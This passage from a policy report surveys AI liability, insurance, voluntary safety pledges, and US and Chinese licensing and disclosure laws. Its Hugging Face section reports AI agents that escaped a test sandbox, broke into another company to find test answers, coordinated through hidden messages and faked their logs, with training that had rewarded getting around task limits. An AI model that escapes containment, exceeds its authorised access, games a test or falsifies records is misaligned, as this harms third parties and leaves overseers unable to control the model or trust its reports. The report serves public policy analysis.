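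Others in Congress have tried to limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers who published technical details about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. But a House draft of June 2026 revived the idea and would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft combines an override with a federal duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most American injury claims arise under state law, so an override without an exception for them could block the lawsuits the administration says it relies on.

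### A company cannot pay more than it owns

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem," in which a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.2% risk each year of a disaster that would cost other people $500 billion. Better containment would halve the risk and cost the developer $300 million a year. Society would benefit, because this would prevent an average of 0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million of harm a year. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so containment would save it an average of 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year. If victims have an even chance of proving their case, the saving falls to $25 million. A company that considered only money would not buy the containment, and the threat of larger awards would not change that decision.

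*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Google could probably pay the full amount from one year's profit.

Character.AI could not have paid anything close to it. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. People with unsettled claims against a bankrupt company are generally paid after its secured lenders and share what is left with other creditors. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,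 citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and the company also blamed high development costs. But the bankruptcy shows why Garcia's lawyers had wanted Google as a defendant.

Being based abroad can also protect a company from paying damages. No treaty obliges American and Chinese courts to enforce each other's damages awards. A victim in Ohio who wins a lawsuit against a developer in Hangzhou may be able to collect only from the developer's assets in the United States.

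### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of disaster while it still had money. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that claims could be paid from more than their own assets.

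In the example above, the developer cannot pay for $450 billion of the possible harm, which at a 0.2% annual risk averages $900 million a year. Suppose the same poor containment also creates a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. Punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident would cost the developer an average of $900 million a year, equal to the harm it cannot pay for. Better containment would also halve the chance of the minor accident, saving an average of $450 million a year in punitive damages on top of the original $50 million. The developer would then gain by spending the $300 million.

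*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The punitive award in the example is 900 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If their estimate were ten times too low, containment would save the developer only $95 million, and the developer would again do nothing. A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Some foreign courts, including Germany's, refuse to enforce American punitive awards.

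Compulsory insurance also has limits. In the 1980s, uncertainty about injury claims panicked American insurers, and makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to buy cover.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes instead that the government insure the largest losses and charge each developer according to its risk. In the example, the annual fee would be $900 million, or $450 million with better containment. The fee would give the developer an incentive to reduce risk before any accident or trial. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities, and a government could not pay either if it did not survive the disaster.

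### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced the problem of uninsurable accidents when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must buy insurance, now $500 million for each large site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, so each owner has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. The law caps liability at the combined total of about $16 billion, though Congress may decide to provide more.

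Western European governments adopted a similar system in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the IAEA's members drew up the Vienna Convention for the rest of the world in 1963. Both make only the operator liable, regardless of fault, and require it to hold insurance or other security. The minimum under the revised Paris Convention is €700 million. As a rule, the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims, and other members must enforce their judgments. This removes the problem of collecting compensation abroad, but only among members. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention in 1986 and paid farmers in Western Europe nothing for the damage Chernobyl did.

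Victims had a single defendant to claim against, did not have to prove carelessness, and could rely on money set aside in advance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The industry got a cap on liability and predictable premiums, and reactor suppliers were protected from ruinous lawsuits. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it.

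Japan did not cap its nuclear operator's liability, but the operator still could not pay. Japan required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima plant, and compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion. The company survived only because the government took control of it and supplied most of the money.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the nuclear model for AI, with strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers in the worst accidents. It argues that a cap does little extra harm because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. This holds only if the cap is at least as high as those assets. With a cap of $20 billion, improving containment would save the developer in the example $20 million instead of $50 million.

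An American nuclear operator controls its own reactor and must prove it has liability cover to keep its licence. But once a developer publishes its model's weights, it has no control over the copies, and the people who run them may have no insurance or assets.

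## 2023–2026: Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies

Lawsuits and insurance deal with harm that has already happened. Since 2023, governments have also asked AI companies to publicly promise to take certain precautions. The companies have made four main joint pledges, none of which sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge | Companies that signed | Notable absentees | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
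| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 by July 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft | xAI and all Chinese developers | Test models before release and protect them from theft |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first and 20 by early 2025, including xAI and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Set risk limits, and stop work on any model that would exceed them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | Have internal teams, outside auditors and the board check safety controls |
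| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to red-team their models before release, meaning that staff and outside experts would attack the models to find dangers. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, report each major model's abilities and limits, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The companies said they would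 keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect.

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. But each company chose its own limits, so it could keep its promise by setting them high.

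### How well companies kept their promises

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 published safety frameworks in March 2025, when 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments. One of the 12, from Elon Musk's xAI, was a draft, and xAI missed its May deadline for finishing it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A company that scored zero had published nothing that earned a point, but it might still have had good security. Companies have reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but without that information outsiders can't tell whether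 they have kept their promises.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. The criteria were the researchers' own and were stricter than anything the companies had agreed to. But one gap concerns the pledge itself, because the companies generally failed to say what abilities in a model would make them pause development.

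Even a fairly clear breach can end in an argument about wording. In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public but published no safety report until the following month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was keeping its promises, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

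### Companies that changed their promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team doing this research less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change.

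In September 2023, Anthropic went further than its rivals by promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and it would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals.

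Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He welcomed the new reports but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement cited the dropped commitment as one reason and accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it.

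Anthropic says it dropped its commitment to pause because stopping would put it at a disadvantage in a race with competitors, but the commitment was most useful in that situation. The company may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. The commitment had been public for more than two years, and Anthropic could still withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

### The White House accord

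Donald Trump's administration also relied on promises. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a framework under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The government decided not to publish the text. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). It also appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Other critics objected that the public cannot check whether companies follow the rules, because only the companies have seen them.

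The next agreement was public. On 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

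1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rivals also find it hard to police each other. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of one another's models in 2025, but a plan to stress-test each other's public models in 2026 was only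 nearly agreed, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*.

In early December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

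Dates make the promises easier to check, because a company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. But each company chooses its own auditor and could presumably replace one it found too critical. The accord creates no regulator to inspect and discipline these auditors. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but Congress created such a regulator for audit firms in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal.

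### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron, included governments as well as companies. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but neither the United States nor China signed.

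Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That goes further than many pledges, which take effect only when a company is about to release a model. Other promises are looser, such as the one to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Under that wording, a company that now allows little outside testing could argue that it need not allow more.

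The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little to the law in countries with demanding standards and requires nothing of developers in countries that have none. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The Seoul commitments had at least required each company to set its own limits.

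### How a broken promise can lead to a penalty

A company's promise to the public is not usually a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. But laws that punish companies for misleading people can still apply to voluntary promises.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their choices. A first broken promise often leads only to an order to stop the deception, and large fines become possible if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, told users that they could keep information private, then shared some of it anyway. In 2011 it settled the FTC's case without a fine by accepting an order to stop misleading people about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC opened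 an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 under its consumer protection powers.

Safety pledges fit this law imperfectly. Evidence can disprove a claim such as "we test every model before release", but it is hard to show that a company broke a pledge such as "we aim to hold a meeting". A company can usually change a policy for the future if it says so openly, as Anthropic did. It could also argue that people who pay for a chatbot to help with homework do not choose it for its maker's policy on catastrophic risks. The August framework is unpublished, so it could hardly have misled consumers.

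Investors may have a stronger claim, because safety failures can affect the value of their shares. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The same law covers publicly traded AI companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. A company going public faces a stricter rule, since investors who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" about its chatbots, according to Duball. Such warnings inform investors but make it harder for them to complain later. Damages in these cases go to shareholders, even if other people suffered the physical harm.

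A customer can also write a pledge into a contract. A government that buys AI services could require the supplier to keep its safety framework and admit auditors, and withhold payment or cancel the contract if it does not. Under the American False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition of payment can owe three times the government's loss. Contract terms only influence companies that want the contract, and they last only as long as the customer insists on them.

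### Inspectors by invitation

Whichever law applies, someone has to check whether a company kept its promise. In September 2026, more than 100 AI experts signed a letter asking every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it. One signatory, David Duvenaud, had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour. He said companies should not be "grading their own homework", and that evaluators need deep access and protection from retaliation and political capture (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

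Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outsiders, and they announced their arrangements that autumn. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, said that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

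Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The METR staff may see as much as bank examiners do, but the law gives examiners a right of access, and the agency that sends them can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a critical report and hope that customers, investors or officials respond.

Treaty inspectors have a similar legal advantage, because the IAEA's Board can report a government to the Security Council for locking them out. If OpenAI restricted an assessor's access, the assessor could complain publicly but would have no comparable board to appeal to. But assessors may work alongside a company's staff every day, while the IAEA's routine inspectors visit agreed points in declared facilities. Assessors can also publish their findings directly, whereas the IAEA keeps confidential most of what its inspectors learn about individual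 plants.

Leading AI companies agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has no legal power to make them do so. In 2026 the US government blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access, so even those that wanted to keep their promise could not. The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026).

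### Speed against the pressure to defect

Companies can adopt pledges faster than governments can pass laws. Seven companies signed pledges in July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act after proposing it. Pledges can also draw on knowledge that officials lack, and a company can update its tests within weeks when a new danger appears. Pledges may still be worth having if they prompt companies to hire safety staff and write procedures that would not otherwise exist.

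Competition makes voluntary safety pledges fragile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has promised three months of safety tests before each release, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. If its rivals also wait, releasing early would give it a lead worth $800 million, so it waits. But if one rival releases early, waiting would cost the developer $2 billion in lost customers, so it releases early too. With these numbers, companies keep the pledge as long as they expect each other to, and one defector is enough to end it. If the lead were worth more than $1 billion, the pledge would fail even among companies that trusted each other.

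The companies that did not sign therefore matter. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed either one. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment both follow the same logic as the example. Haste can also weaken precautions inside a company that has signed. Months before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI executives were calling for faster model testing and staff warnings about security went unheeded, according to company emails that The New York Times obtained and Duball summarised.

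Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an October 2026 letter that voluntary commitments were not enough for models capable of cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures.

Pledges can also become the basis for laws. The EU's code of practice and a California statute both draw on safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI described the White House commitments as building blocks for federal rules. A company that already keeps a pledge has a reason to support making it law, because the law would also bind competitors that don't keep it. The September accord says that governments may eventually write its measures into law, but Trump continues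 to oppose federal legislation and has said that AI companies should police themselves.

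## 2023–2026: Licensing and disclosure laws in the United States and China

A government that does not want to rely on AI companies' promises can require them to get permission before releasing a model, or to disclose what they are doing. China requires approval before a chatbot is released to the public. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, but Congress has passed neither a licensing law nor a disclosure law.

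### What a licence adds

Nobody in the United States may run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company has to show in advance that its reactor will be safe, and the NRC can refuse a licence. In January 2022 it turned down Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

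The NRC can also shut down a plant that already has a licence. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. The two reactors stayed shut for about two years. The NRC also fined the owner $1.25 million, far less than the electricity sales lost over those two years.

A disclosure law requires a company to reveal information, such as how it tests its products, and penalizes it for withholding that information or lying about it. A company that truthfully reports a dangerous product has complied, so someone else has to find another way to stop the product.

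Suppose releasing a model three months early is worth $800 million to its developer. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not deter the developer, but a licensing authority that can take the model off the market can eliminate most of that gain. Licensing may be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear reactors, because a developer might train a model secretly or in another country, while a reactor is hard to hide and cannot move abroad.

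### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license work on AI models above a certain level of ability, and take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards. Microsoft suggested the same month that governments also license the data centres that run such models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body with the power to audit companies.

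Critics were suspicious because leading companies were asking for the licences. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that large companies were exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that would burden open-source competitors. Altman had suggested exempting small firms, but a firm that outgrew the exemption would have to apply for a licence with fewer lawyers than its established rivals had.

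Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they license. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since AI companies employ many of the people who understand the models best.

It was also unclear what an applicant would have to prove. NRC engineers can check a calculation of what happens when a cooling pipe breaks, but in 2023 there was no agreed test of whether a language model was safe to release. Officials might therefore have refused licences arbitrarily or granted them because the paperwork was good.

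Delay was another concern. The NRC took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. People who think AI is advancing too fast see some delay as a reason to have licences, but a slow regulator could also hold up a safer model while the public kept using an older one.

Congress did not act, but in October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

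### China's approval before release

China introduced something close to a licensing requirement while Americans were debating one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm.

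In practice the process has three stages.

1. The company tests its model and training data against a national standard.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests.
3. The CAC in Beijing reviews the file and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

The standard, first published in February 2024, lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions about them and puts a random 1,000 to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

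Officials call this a filing, but companies must complete it before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not offer it to everyone until the end of August. By March 2025 the CAC had listed 346 services.

An early draft of the Measures set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version instead refers to penalties in other laws, including a data-protection law that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual revenue. Authorities can also suspend a service or have rule-breaking foreign services blocked, whereas the Dutch authorities had no comparable way to stop Clearview.

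Regulators have used these powers mostly on smaller operators. Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect, and a regulator in Chongqing ordered a local company to stop offering an unregistered chatbot. In June 2025 the CAC said a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products.

China's system shows that a government can make its AI companies wait for approval without destroying the industry. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because the tests mainly examine what a chatbot tells the public. The Measures exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a powerful model and use it on its own computers without filing anything. They also do not control what people abroad do with a Chinese model after downloading its weights.

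### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but it did not require a licence. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of top speed would take about five months to do that many calculations.

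Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

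Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

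He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must:

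- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report "critical safety incidents";
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them.

If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state cannot reject a framework for being too weak.

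Legislators softened the bill to win support. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and removed contractors from the new whistleblower protection (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). That protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrowing that Winshell criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no rule.

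A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it, though fines for several violations could add up to more.

Supporters of this approach think governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and officials check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument depends on companies disclosing the important facts and on somebody checking them.

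The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". That August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

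### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The final version followed on 27 March 2026. The changes cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third such law on 6 July 2026.

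| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | The same revenue threshold, and similar definitions | Large developers, in a law modelled on the other two |
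| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models | Similar to California's | Similar, plus an independent audit every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations than for a first |
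| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office can also write detailed rules. The office could therefore tighten some duties without a new law.

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor can find that a company is ignoring its framework, which outsiders could rarely prove. But the company hires the auditor and can still pass the audit by keeping undemanding promises.

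These laws may matter beyond the three states because a developer will usually sell the same model across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a "de facto national compliance standard" for this reason. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported, so pulling out would be very costly.

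### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet and apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

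Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without yet knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models, including one it had never released, had done it, and called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". Nobody had told the models to attack another company.

OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general said that OpenAI did not know anything had escaped, and that it identified its own products as the cause only after Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed the unusual activity but did not connect it to Hugging Face.

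OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the models had done. Their report in late August described a swarm of agents, copies of a model working on their own, that had left each other messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

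OpenAI's investigation found that warning signs had appeared weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around the limits of a task.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

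1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

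No one died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but this did not count because no one was injured.

Deception is harder to rule out because the law does not require a victim. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. But the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The attorney general would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about faked logs. His office did not change its position afterwards, and told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

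The public would have learned little from a duty to report the incident. OpenAI disclosed it sooner than the 15-day deadline would have required, and reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary that does not name companies. A reporting duty would have mattered more for incidents that nobody outside the companies had noticed. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

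Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin thinks the bill's audits would have pushed companies to prevent such failures. His group, Encode, campaigned for both bills. The audits might have had that effect, but the first annual ones would not have been due until 2026. A company also can make little use of the power to shut a model down if it does not know the model has escaped.

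On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to watch for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack but not an escape that stayed inside OpenAI's own network.

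### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

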